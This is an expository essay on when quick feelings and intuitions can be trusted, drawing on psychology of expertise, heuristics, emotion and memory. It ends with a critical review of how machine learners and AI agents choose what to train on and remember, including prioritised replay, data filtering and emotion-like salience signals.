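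Either way, it is misleading to say that the feeling does the classifying, but a feeling that results from a verdict can still be useful afterwards. *No Need to Get Emotional?* argues that emotions are heuristics for judging value, so a person who feels guilty may conclude that they have done wrong without going over what they did. It accepts that guilt sometimes follows a judgement that one has done wrong, but argues that the guilt can then support that judgement. Similarly, someone who was frightened on a certain path last winter may still fear and avoid it this year, even if the cause is gone and they have forgotten what it was.

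Some philosophers have gone further and treated appraisal as looking something up in a memory store that is closed to the rest of the mind. This would explain why people still fear spiders they know are harmless. *Emotional Appraisal is not Memory* disputes this account using an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. They taught rats that the appearance of one lever, along with a sound, meant a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, and the rats learned to avoid that lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies run short of salt. The rats immediately approached the lever, although they had never tasted the water in that state.

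If the rats had stored only the judgment "bad", they would have needed new experiences of the salt to change it, as rats acting from habit do in Daw and colleagues' account. Instead, they seem to have remembered that the lever predicted salt and evaluated the salt according to what their bodies needed. So at least some quick reactions combine a learned cue with the animal's present state. But liking salt is very different from human fear, and phobias show that not every appraisal is so flexible.

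*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated characters, draws on Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch's theory that appraisal is always fast and automatic, while the inferences that build up a person's picture of the situation can be fast or slow. This would explain why fear sometimes comes late. The person in the house might ignore the creak, remember ten minutes later that the cat is at the vet's, and only then become afraid. In their theory, the slow part is realising that the cat can't have made the noise, and the appraisal that follows is immediate.

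This description is sensible, but it makes the claim that appraisal is fast hard to test, because one can always assign the slow part to inference. It also means that System 1 doesn't classify situations alone. Deliberation can supply the decisive cue, as it did for the customer who got angry after an hour with a phone contract.

*Automatic threat processing shows evidence of exclusivity* (2023), a commentary on De Neys's article, objects that his case against exclusivity rests on a limited sample of psychological research, and that the automatic processing of threats is exclusive to intuition. Plausibly, nobody can deliberate within a tenth of a second, so the early response to a snake may well be one that only System 1 can produce. But people can classify a situation as dangerous through either intuition or deliberation. For example, a walker on a beach who works out from a tide table that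 the way back will soon be under water has good reason to be afraid, and probably will be.

The commentary and De Neys may therefore both be right, since most of his evidence is about which answers people can reach, while the commentary is about a process. The best candidates for exclusive reactions are reflexes such as the startle at a sudden bang, which people can imitate but can't produce by reasoning.

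## When quick feelings deserve trust

A quick feeling can be useful without being good evidence. It may be worth searching the house after every suspicious creak, but fear is good evidence of a burglar only if it arises much more often when there is one than when there isn't.

In 2009 Kahneman published an article with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had spent much of his career studying experts with good intuitions. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that they expected to disagree about many things and found themselves agreeing most of the time. They accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog. Intuition of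 this kind requires two conditions:

1. The environment is regular, so that the cues a person can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but the bets they have learned to make are profitable over time.

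Feeling confident in an intuition is not a reason to trust it. Kahneman and Klein say that skilled and mistaken intuitions feel the same to the person having them. People tend to be confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Someone who hears the same rumour from three friends may feel sure of it, although all three got it from one person. So to decide whether to trust an intuition, we have to look at where the person learned it.

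### Four occupations

Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, and opponents often punish a bad move quickly. By one estimate, masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take them about 10,000 hours to learn.

Quick judgments are also fairly reliable in firefighting. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein found signs that commanders had compared two or more options in less than 12 percent of cases. In over 80 percent, they intuitively recognised the situation as typical and knew a typical response. They then deliberately checked that response by imagining carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they saw a problem. The study only describes how commanders decide, so it can't show whether another method would have worked better.

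Stock picking seems to fail the first condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict a share's future price, the present price would already reflect it. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) report in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* that 67 percent of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, as did 79 percent in 2025. Successful funds also stayed successful no more often than chance would predict. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, only 4.5 percent of the top half of these funds remained there over five years, while chance alone would give ½⁴, or about 6 percent. Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski report in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* that no American share fund in the top quarter in 2020 stayed there for the next four years, but chance alone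 would keep only one fund in 256 there.

But a fund's results combine many decisions, and some of these may be skilled. In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2021) examined 783 portfolios run by professional managers. The shares the managers bought beat randomly chosen additions to their existing holdings by more than one percentage point a year. But when they sold, they lost about 0.8 points a year compared with selling a randomly chosen holding. The managers said they put their effort into finding shares to buy, and sold mainly to raise money for those purchases. One manager deleted a company's name from the research files after selling its shares, which would remove any feedback on the sale.

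When managers sold a company's shares on the day it announced its earnings, their sales did better than random sales would have. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues conclude that the managers could sell well when something drew their attention to a holding. The new information in the announcements could also explain the improvement, but buying did not improve on the same days. These results support relying on careful research more than on feelings about shares.

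Clinical judgement has a poor record in long-term prediction. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or other mechanical rule. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. In many such studies the formula used less information than the expert. One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same answer to the same case every time. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, presumably because of this consistency.

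Interviews can also add confidence without adding accuracy. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had students predict other students' grades from useful background information, with or without an interview. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a nearly random rule. Interviewers were as confident in their impressions as they were with real answers, and interviewing made their predictions worse. Kahneman had a similar experience when he interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew how each would do, and still felt this after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

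An occupation is too broad a category for deciding whose quick feelings to trust. Auditors may be good at judging unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud. A therapist quickly sees whether a remark upsets a client, but may never learn how the client is doing ten years later.

### Kind and wicked environments

People can learn the wrong lesson even from quick and plentiful feedback. Early in the twentieth century, a New York doctor became known for recognising typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues, predicted the disease, and was regularly right. But he was giving them typhoid himself, because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

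The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment like this "wicked", and one with accurate and plentiful feedback "kind". *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the difference by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they use what they learned. In a kind environment, the two match apart from random error. The table shows some mismatches for a manager who hires people by their test scores.

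| Mismatch | What happens to the manager |
|---|---|
| Missing cases | The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have done |
| Changed cases | The strongest applicants stop applying, and the manager doesn't notice |
| Self-fulfilling judgements | New employees do well because they get excellent mentors |
| Irrelevant cue | The manager goes by appearance, which has nothing to do with the work |

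More experience helps with random errors, since they tend to cancel out. It may not help with these mismatches. For example, a manager who never sees rejected applicants still won't see them after 20 years.

Feelings can also keep people from having the experiences that would correct them. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly and so never find out whether it would have gone better the next time. A child who avoids all dogs after one bite won't discover that most dogs are gentle, whereas a child who trusts a bad-tempered dog will soon learn that it bites. Experience should therefore correct misplaced liking more easily than misplaced fear.

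### How ignoring information can help

A feeling that depends on two or three cues leaves out most of what a person could know. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that this can make a judgement more accurate as well as quicker. His explanation relies on a result from statistics. Apart from noise that no method can predict,

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the estimates would change if the method learned from a different sample. Using more information often reduces bias but increases variance, because the method also fits chance patterns in the sample.

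Suppose you want to estimate how good a restaurant is. Its true average rating, which you don't know, is 3.9 stars, and the average for the town is 3.5. Individual reviews have a variance of 1, so the average of four reviews has a variance of ¼.

| Estimate | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 4 reviews | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Town average, ignoring the reviews | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
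| 40% reviews, 60% town average | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average of 25 reviews | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Guessing the town average works better than relying on the reviews when there are four of them, but worse when there are seven or more. Even with four, the third row shows that giving the reviews some weight is better than ignoring them. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed more generally that simple heuristics can beat ordinary statistical methods, but that giving information less weight works better than discarding it. It is hard to know how much weight to give.

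Gigerenzer's best-known evidence concerns a rule called "take the best". A person using it to decide which of two cities is larger checks cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is the capital, and chooses the city favoured by the first cue that distinguishes them. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues, on 20 data sets. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to set up the two methods (77 percent correct against 75), but take the best was more accurate on new data (71 percent against 68). Hogarth and colleagues explain that rules like this succeed partly because cues overlap, so the first cue already contains much of the information in the others.

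How far a quick judgment can be trusted depends partly on which information the person ignores. Kahneman and Klein describe Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four, and ask readers to guess her grade average. Most people guess grades about as impressive as her early reading, although early reading predicts grades only weakly. If the correlation were 0.3 and Julie's reading had been two standard deviations above average, the best guess would put her grades only 0.6 standard deviations above average. People who match her grades to her reading ignore what is typical of students, the one kind of information that the simplest restaurant rule uses.

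### Which tasks and which standards

Gigerenzer and Kahneman could agree on nearly all of this and still describe human judgement very differently, because they draw on different tasks. Researchers on heuristics and biases look for problems in which a shortcut gives a different answer from a rule of logic or probability, while researchers like Klein look for experts who succeed. Neither set of cases shows how often people's intuitions are wrong in daily life, just as a book of optical illusions doesn't show how often people misjudge the length of a line.

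Klein's and Kahneman's sides also judge expertise by different standards. Klein's colleagues usually count people as experts if others in the same occupation recognise them as the best. Kahneman's side prefers to compare people's judgments with the best that could be made from the same information. An experienced clinician who judges better than any beginner but worse than a simple formula might therefore pass the first test but would fail the second.

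Gigerenzer also disputes some of the rules that people supposedly break. Far fewer people make the mistake in the Linda problem when the question asks how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. He takes this to show that people reason well about frequencies and that questions about the probability of a single case are ambiguous. But a person who can avoid the mistake when the question is about frequencies still makes it when the question is worded differently, and everyday problems aren't always worded in the helpful way.

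Letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate is an error by any standard of good judgement. If you ask people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and then ask for an estimate, they will give a much higher number than if you had started with $30,000. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by about $35,000. Researchers have found large effects of this kind, called anchoring, in courtrooms and property sales.

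### Whether a feeling can justify a belief

Philosophers have a related question about emotions, which is whether being afraid of something can justify the belief that it is dangerous. An argument that it can goes like this:

1. Feelings respond reliably to evaluative features of a situation, as fear responds to danger and guilt to wrongdoing.
2. If a response reliably goes with a feature, having the response can justify a belief that the feature is present.
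3. So feelings can justify evaluative beliefs.

The first premise is ambiguous, because "reliable" could mean that a response rarely misses a danger or that it rarely gives a false alarm. Fear is often reliable only in the first sense. Fear at the creak on the stairs would then be some evidence of an intruder but wouldn't justify believing there is one. Other fears, such as an experienced commander's fear that a floor will collapse, may be reliable in both senses.

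Guilt is harder to assess than fear. We can compare people's fears with how often they get hurt, but we can check whether guilt goes with wrongdoing only by making other moral judgements, which may themselves depend on feelings. Moral feelings also rarely get the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. These problems make the premise that guilt is reliable much harder to support, though they don't show that guilt is unreliable.

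The second premise is a version of reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. Laurence BonJour objected with the example of a clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York. His power is reliable, but it seems unreasonable for him to trust it. If that is right, a person also needs some reason to think their feelings are reliable, and a good record would be enough. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in intensive care could tell that newborn babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. They couldn't at first explain how, but they had seen many sick babies and found out what happened to them.

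*No Need to Get Emotional?* defends a modest form of the conclusion. If emotions are heuristics, they can provide reasons for evaluative beliefs, and sometimes even be more accurate than reflection, without being the "highest court of appeal" on what is good or bad.

The philosopher Michael Brady objects that a feeling only stands in for reasons a person could state. If a bull with sharp horns is running at you, its horns and speed are reasons both to be afraid and to believe that you are in danger. Counting your fear as a further reason would count them twice. In Brady's view, the value of fear is that it makes you look for such reasons.

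The nurses are a good answer to Brady. Their unease responded to signs they had not put into words, some of which were not yet in the medical literature, so it gave them evidence that their stated reasons left out. A feeling can also help when it responds only to what you have already noticed, just as a second doctor's opinion of the same X-ray can help if the first doctor may have misread it. But fear adds no evidence if it responds only to things you have already weighed correctly. A weaker reply to Brady is that fear and judgement detect different things, because what is frightening is often dangerous but not always, as with large harmless spiders. This reply doesn't remove the problem, because you could still be counting the same horns twice, once as frightening and once as dangerous.

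### Feelings and numbers

Feelings respond weakly to quantity. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to cover oil ponds with nets so that migrating birds wouldn't drown in them. People who were told the nets would save 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. The usual explanation is that people imagine one exhausted bird soaked in oil and name a sum that matches how they feel about it.

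The survey also described the three numbers as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population, so people may have thought that all three were small. David Schkade and John Payne later repeated the survey and asked people to think aloud as they answered. The number of birds again made little difference, but many people talked about paying a fair share or about the environment in general, and some just made up a number. This supported the original result more than the explanation for it. Many other surveys of this type have found that people will pay more to save more, though often not in proportion.

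An experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich is better evidence about feeling. They asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. People offered more for four pandas when dots represented the animals, but about the same for one as for four when they saw cute pictures.

The same weakness may affect how people respond to slow dangers. *No Need to Get Emotional?* gives the example of smoking, whose harms are too gradual and distant to cause much alarm. People can correct for this fairly well by deliberating, because they can multiply, or compare 2,000 birds with 200,000 side by side. But they can't work out by deliberation alone how much one bird is worth to them, and may have to go back to the feeling for that.

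### Feelings from the wrong source

A feeling can also be a poor guide when something other than the situation being judged caused it. In 1974 Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron had a woman interview men on a high, swaying footbridge in Canada and give them her phone number. Nine of the 18 men who took the number called her, compared with two of the 16 who took it on a low, solid bridge. Dutton and Aron suggested that the men on the high bridge had mistaken some of their fear for attraction. The groups were small, and men who choose to cross a frightening bridge may also be bolder about phoning strangers.

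People can discount a feeling when they attribute it to something irrelevant, as participants did in Schwarz and Clore's experiment with the room. But the room wasn't the real cause of their mood, and a similar mistake could make someone ignore a feeling worth attending to. A buyer who blames coffee for their unease about a contract may sign it when they should have read it again. Deliberation can suggest possible sources of a feeling, but people can't directly observe which one is correct.

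### When the environment has changed

A skilled intuition can go out of date. A fire commander learns from experience how long a room can burn before flashover, the moment when nearly everything in it catches fire. According to the Fire Safety Research Institute's *Firefighter Health and Safety Research*, modern furnishings can cut that time from over 29 minutes to as little as three or four. Lightweight wooden floors also fail much sooner than solid ones. A commander who learned in older houses might see a familiar amount of smoke and feel there is still time to go inside.

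The second condition has weakened too. Claims Journal (2013) lists risks that experts presented to American fire officials, including less experience because there are fewer fires, and less time to assess each fire. In Firehouse's *Workshop*, an instructor complains that new firefighters get only a couple of hours on fire behaviour and building construction. NWCG's *2019 WOR* (2019), a training note for wildland firefighters, compares experience to a tray of slides and warns that matching a new fire to an old slide can lead to shortcuts. These sources give good reason to expect more mistakes from commanders' intuitions, though none of them measures how often those intuitions are now wrong.

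Deliberation can help if someone knows about the change. A commander who has read the test results can set a time limit and follow it even when the fire feels manageable. But the old feeling may persist until new experience replaces it, and someone who hasn't heard about the change has no reason to distrust that feeling. Kahneman and Klein think that real experts are often good at noticing when a situation is unusual, but this works best when the change is visible, and a sofa full of synthetic foam can look just like an old one.

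### When people craft the cues

In the cases so far, nobody is trying to deceive the person with the feeling. But the more reliable a cue is, the more reason a swindler has to fake it. For example, a swindler might phone a grandmother, pretend to be her grandson and beg for bail money. Suppose that grandmothers in some town get ten real calls like this a year and one false one. Panic at such a call is then good evidence of a real emergency. If swindlers start making 90 calls a year and the real calls stay at ten, 90 percent of the calls are false, though each grandmother feels the same panic.

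Exploiting a feeling can also be benign. Hogarth and colleagues mention placebos, which work because patients draw the wrong lesson from their experience of real medicine.

Deliberating during the call may not help much, because the caller controls the information and can answer the grandmother's questions. He can also keep her from thinking by insisting that the money arrive within the hour. She would do better to hang up and phone her grandson on his usual number, which gives her evidence the caller can't control. A rule like this is easier to follow if she adopted it before the phone rang.

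### Finding reasons for the first feeling

People often deliberate to find reasons to keep a feeling, but all these repairs assume that they deliberate to find out whether it is right. Wason and Evans's participants, for example, justified whichever solution they were given. Dana and colleagues' interviewers interpreted nearly meaningless answers as if they made sense. *No Need to Get Emotional?* mentions "moral dumbfounding", in which people are so disgusted by an act that they go on condemning it even when they can't find a reason they themselves accept.

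People can also do this without meaning to. In the question about German cars, people work out an average deliberately, but the high number has already made them think of Mercedes and BMWs. A manager who takes a dislike to an applicant may likewise remember mostly the awkward moments of the interview, and then reason fairly from biased memories. More time to think wouldn't correct that unless the manager also looked at something new, such as the applicant's previous work.

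Klein's remedy is to have people argue against themselves. In a "premortem", a team that has settled on a plan imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman and Klein both recommend the method, because people think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain, and because teams tend to suppress doubts once they have committed to a plan. Someone still has to judge which criticisms matter.

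## Deciding what to learn from and remember

A manager who remembers only the awkward moments of an interview can't go back and weigh the others. But nobody can store everything, so people have to select, usually before they have thought carefully about what matters. Machines that learn have the same problem. The argument for selecting by a quick signal has three premises:

1. A learner can't study or store everything it takes in.
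2. A signal that costs little to compute can predict which inputs are worth studying or storing.
3. The learner loses less through the signal's mistakes than it saves by studying fewer inputs.

If all three are true, the learner should screen everything first and study only what passes.

The first premise is clearly true of people. It is less obvious for machines, which can store years of conversation cheaply. But machines still need computing time to train on data, and a larger memory is harder to search.

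The third premise depends on what the learner would do otherwise. Suppose a student has 25 hours to find the useful articles in a pile of 1,000, and each takes ten minutes to read. The student could read 150 at random and expect to find 15 percent of the useful ones. Glancing at every article for half a minute would leave time to read the 100 most promising, which might include 80 percent of the useful ones. Even if they included only 20 percent, screening would be better than choosing at random. But if each glance took a minute and a half, the student would have no time left to read anything. And if one article contained a warning that the student's experiment could explode, finding 80 percent of the useful articles would not be good enough, because the student could still miss that one.

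### What arousal does to memory

The second premise is the hardest to assess. In people, one candidate for the easily computed signal is arousal, the bodily alertness that comes with both fear and excitement. *A vagal route to memory*, a 2025 review, calls memory a "highly selective filter" that favours emotional events over mundane ones.

The neurobiologist James McGaugh proposed that arousal strengthens consolidation, the process that turns a fragile new memory into a lasting one. According to *Enhanced mnemonic discrimination for emotional memories*, most human studies have found that people remember arousing material better after days or weeks, but not immediately. If arousal helped only by making people pay attention, the advantage should appear at once.

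Experiments with stress hormones support the same conclusion. *Glucocorticoid-induced enhancement of extinction* reports that a drug that blocks the production of glucocorticoids, a group of stress hormones, impairs consolidation in animals and people. Giving the hormones shortly after training improves long-term memory. Since the training is already over, the hormones can't work by changing what the learner pays attention to during it.

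Such a delay could be useful because people often discover only afterwards that something mattered. A walker may take no interest in a dog that bites them a minute later. If the walker's brain had to decide what to remember when they first saw the dog, it might discard the open gate the dog came through.

However, arousal strengthens memory for only some parts of an event. *Tell me why* points out that people tend to keep the gist of an emotional experience and forget more of the details. Mara Mather and Matthew Sutherland offered an explanation in *Arousal-Biased Competition in Perception and Memory* (2011). Things compete for attention and memory, and those that stand out or matter to the person's goals have an advantage. In Mather and Sutherland's theory, arousal increases that advantage.

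In *Evidence for Arousal-Biased Competition in Perceptual Learning*, people searched for a line tilted at 55 degrees among lines tilted at 80 degrees. They later picked the target from five lines more accurately in a session with arousing stimuli. Arousal can also affect memory for what came just before it. *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* describes studies in which an emotional stimulus improved memory for a neutral object people had just seen if they were prioritizing that object, and impaired it if they were not.

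The evidence that arousal suppresses unimportant things is less consistent. In *Encoding of goal-relevant stimuli is strengthened by emotional arousal in memory*, people saw a set of objects, with a cue pointing to two of them, and then an arousing signal. The signal improved memory for objects that mattered to the task but did not impair memory for the rest. When the task was to remember all the objects, arousal improved memory for all of them, but more for the cued ones.

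If Mather and Sutherland are right, arousal marks a moment as important, but what people remember from that moment depends on what already had priority. A robbery victim who can't stop looking at the gun may remember it vividly but be unable to describe the robber's face to the police.

### Gain and need

To judge whether arousal or any other signal selects well, we need a standard for what a memory is worth. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed one in 2018, in a theory of replay. When a rat pauses or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus that normally fire at particular places fire in rapid sequences, as if the rat were running a route. Mattar and Daw assume that each step of replay updates the rat's estimate of how good some action is. The value of replaying a step is then

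priority = gain × need

Gain is how much more reward the animal can expect on each visit to a place because the replay has improved its choice there. Need is how many times it can expect to visit the place, with earlier visits counting more than later ones.

Suppose a commuter discovers a side street that saves five minutes and will make the trip 200 times. Remembering the side street is worth 5 × 200 = 1,000 minutes, if we ignore the discount for later visits. The same commuter once lost an hour by joining the wrong queue at an airport and missing a flight, and will use that airport twice more. Remembering the queue is worth 60 × 2 = 120 minutes. The side street is therefore more worth remembering, even though missing the flight was far more upsetting.

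Gain also differs from surprise. If your usual café turns out to be better than you thought, you are surprised but will go there anyway, so the gain is zero. If the café across the road turns out to be better than your usual one, you will switch, and the gain may be large.

The theory explains two patterns of replay seen in recordings from rats. When a rat finds unexpected food, the gain is largest for the places just behind it, where the discovery changes what the rat should do, so replay should run backwards from the food. Before the rat sets off, need is largest for the places ahead, so replay should run forwards. In simulations, agents that replayed experiences in order of priority also learned faster than agents that replayed them at random.

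People's replay fits the theory only partly. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful, as the theory predicts. But after learning the result of their choice, they replayed paths more if they had visited them less often recently. This looks like a way to stop old memories from fading, a purpose the formula leaves out.

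Gain also takes a lot of computation, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants a quick filter. To know how much a replay would improve a choice, an animal would have to work out what the replay would change, and that takes most of the computation needed for the replay itself. Mattar and Daw say they are describing which memories would be best to replay, not how a brain finds them. Their formula is therefore more useful for judging easily computed signals than for filtering memories directly.

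### Surprise as a stand-in

Engineers have mostly used surprise instead, measured as prediction error. An agent that learns by trial and error predicts how much reward will follow an action, and the prediction error is the difference between that prediction and a new estimate based on what happened. In a method called prioritised sweeping, the agent responds to a large error in either direction by updating its estimates for the situations that led to it. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* applies this method to the brain.

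In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same signal in prioritised experience replay. Their agent stored its recent experiences and drew from them repeatedly to learn. The chance of drawing experience *i* was

P(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^α / Σ *p*ₖ^α

where *p*ᵢ is the priority of that experience, such as the size of its last prediction error, and the sum runs over everything in the store. The number α sets how much priority matters. At α = 0, every experience has the same chance. The table shows what happens with three experiences whose errors are 4, 1 and 1.

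| Experience | Error | Chance at α = 0 | Chance at α = 0.5 | Chance at α = 1 | Correction weight at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 33% | 25% | 17% | 2 |
| C | 1 | 33% | 25% | 17% | 2 |

The last column deals with a side effect. If a lever pays out once in ten pulls and the agent keeps replaying the surprising payouts, it will come to expect them too often. So the agent multiplies the size of each update by a weight,

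*w*ᵢ = (1 / (*N* × P(*i*)))^β

where *N* is the number of stored experiences. The table uses β = 1, which corrects fully. Experience A is drawn four times as often as B but counts a quarter as much each time, so both have the same influence on average. The agent still benefits, because it learns from A in several small steps instead of one large step that might overshoot. Schaul and colleagues started with a smaller β and raised it to 1 during training, since some bias does little harm while the agent's estimates are changing quickly anyway. In practice they also divided all the weights by the largest one, so that no update grew. Their agent did better than one that replayed at random on 41 of 49 Atari games.

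### Choosing what to train on

Companies that train language models make a similar selection before training starts. For example, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues released a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu in 2024. They had a large language model rate about 450,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings. They used the smaller model to score the full collection they started with and kept only pages that scored at least 3, which removed more than 90 percent of the text. A test model trained on the remaining text answered 37 percent of the questions on a broad exam correctly, compared with 33 percent for one trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. On school science questions, the scores were 57 percent and 46 percent.

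The small model screens without running the large one, but it learned how to screen from the large model's judgements. Similarly, the doctors' three questions about chest pain depended on research with many patients.

Small models can also help to compare whole collections of text. Ian Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on 25 collections. They could predict from the results of much smaller models which of two collections would produce the better large model, and these predictions were right about 80 percent of the time. That supports the second premise, though the large models had only a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

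The savings are less certain when the signal itself takes a lot of computation to produce. In a 2025 paper, Junjie Yin and Alexander Rush studied how to choose examples for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, and counted the computation spent on choosing. They found that many sophisticated methods were almost never the best use of a fixed amount of computation, because simpler methods left more of it for training. Scoring examples by how well a model predicted them was worthwhile only if the model being trained was about five times as large as the one doing the scoring.

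### Emotional signals in artificial agents

Some designers have given machines an emotion-like signal for the same purpose. The table compares four such systems with versions that lacked the signal.

| System | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective memory network | Accuracy on two sets of emotional recordings | 46.1% and 80.0% | 51.1% and 89.3% |
| LUFY, a chatbot | Questions about the user answered correctly | 52.5% | 44.9% |
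| PsychoAgent | Important memories retrieved | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| Emotional Regulation | Accuracy at classifying pictures | 77.7% | 80.2% |

The first result comes from *Artificial Emotion*, a survey by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025). The network groups its memories by emotional similarity as well as by content. Researchers made both datasets to study emotional expression, so tracking emotion unsurprisingly helps. It might not help with tasks unrelated to emotion, such as recognising birds.

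Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2024), in *Should RAG Chatbots Forget Unimportant Conversations?*, tested the idea on ordinary conversation with LUFY, a chatbot that scores each exchange after a conversation and keeps roughly the top tenth. To set the weights in the score, they had people label exchanges as important or not. On a common scale, emotional arousal got a weight of 2.76, another language model's estimate of the exchange's importance got 0.44, and surprise got −0.28. They measured surprise by how badly GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted the user's words. They suggest that surprise was a poor guide to importance because a car accident may be an everyday event to a language model, though not to the person who was in it.

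Seventeen people then talked with LUFY and two other chatbots for two hours each, and wrote questions about themselves that they wanted the chatbots to be able to answer. LUFY answered fewer of these correctly than a chatbot that kept everything, but the answers it gave were more often right (85 percent against 72 percent). Independent raters also rated its conversations slightly higher, at 3.78 out of 5 against 3.63.

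It isn't clear that arousal caused LUFY's better results. Unlike the other chatbots, LUFY also used its importance scores when looking memories up. Sumida and colleagues also found that the memories it kept matched people's opinions of what was important no better than those of a chatbot that kept whatever it had used most often. Both agreed with a human judge about 15 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random choice and 23 percent for another human judge.

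The design of PsychoAgent's test explains a good deal of why its result looks much stronger. For *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) wrote three stories about people in conflict, such as a mother who finds an unpaid electricity bill. They gave each character 36 emotional memories, each with a salience score from 0 to 1, and marked ten as critical in advance. PsychoAgent picks the 30 memories most similar to the present situation, then keeps the ten with the highest salience. The version without the salience signal keeps the ten most similar.

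In the story about the bill, every critical memory had a salience score of at least 0.82 and no other memory scored above 0.78, so sorting by salience was bound to find the critical ones, provided they were among the 30 of 36 that passed the first step. The experiment shows that the program can use good salience scores, but a real agent would have to produce the scores itself. Five people rated the resulting conversations without knowing which version had produced them. They gave PsychoAgent the highest average rating, but the difference was not statistically significant.

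In *Emotional regulation improves deep learning-based image classification*, Landi, Rodrigues and Chinnici (2026) trained one network to predict the emotion a picture arouses. They combined two picture classifiers, an ordinary one and one that also received the first network's features, and used the predicted emotion to set each one's weight. The table gives the result for one type of network on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of object. With a newer type of network, the improvement was less than one percentage point.

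The learned weights suggest that the improvement came from averaging two classifiers rather than from emotion. In the run that reached 80.2 percent, the weight was 0.5 for every emotion, so the system averaged the two classifiers whatever emotion the picture aroused. Averaging two networks usually improves accuracy because they make different mistakes. In other runs the weights varied widely from one emotion to another, with almost no effect on accuracy. Used alone, the classifier with emotional features did little better than the ordinary one. A comparison with the average of two ordinary classifiers would show whether emotion contributed anything.

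A machine could also choose what to remember by keeping whatever its users seemed to feel strongly about. Tsfasman, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *The Emotion-Memory Link*, tested this idea with 42 people who talked in small groups by video about the Covid-19 pandemic. After each conversation, the participants listed up to ten moments they remembered and found them in the recording. Trained observers rated every 15 seconds of the recording for how pleasant the group's feelings seemed and how aroused the group seemed. These ratings matched what people remembered no better than chance.

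Tsfasman and colleagues point out that observers see only the emotion people show, and someone may cover anger with a polite smile. The timing may also matter, because participants reported their memories straight after the conversation, when arousal usually makes little difference to recall. Asking them again a week later would have been a fairer test.

### Whether emotion adds anything to surprise

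In several designs, the part described as emotional computes something simpler, such as novelty. *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) describes an "amygdaloid salience gate" that controls how strongly a network stores new information. The gate measures novelty by the size of a signal inside the network, which is large when the network first encounters something and smaller after repetition. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) explicitly suggests that the amygdala's signal may just be how the brain implements surprise.

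A signal's name can still be useful to people. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) defines a signal called Insight as the average size of a robot's last few prediction errors. It doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones or change how the robot learns. It is meant to show a human teacher that the robot is learning something even when it keeps failing.

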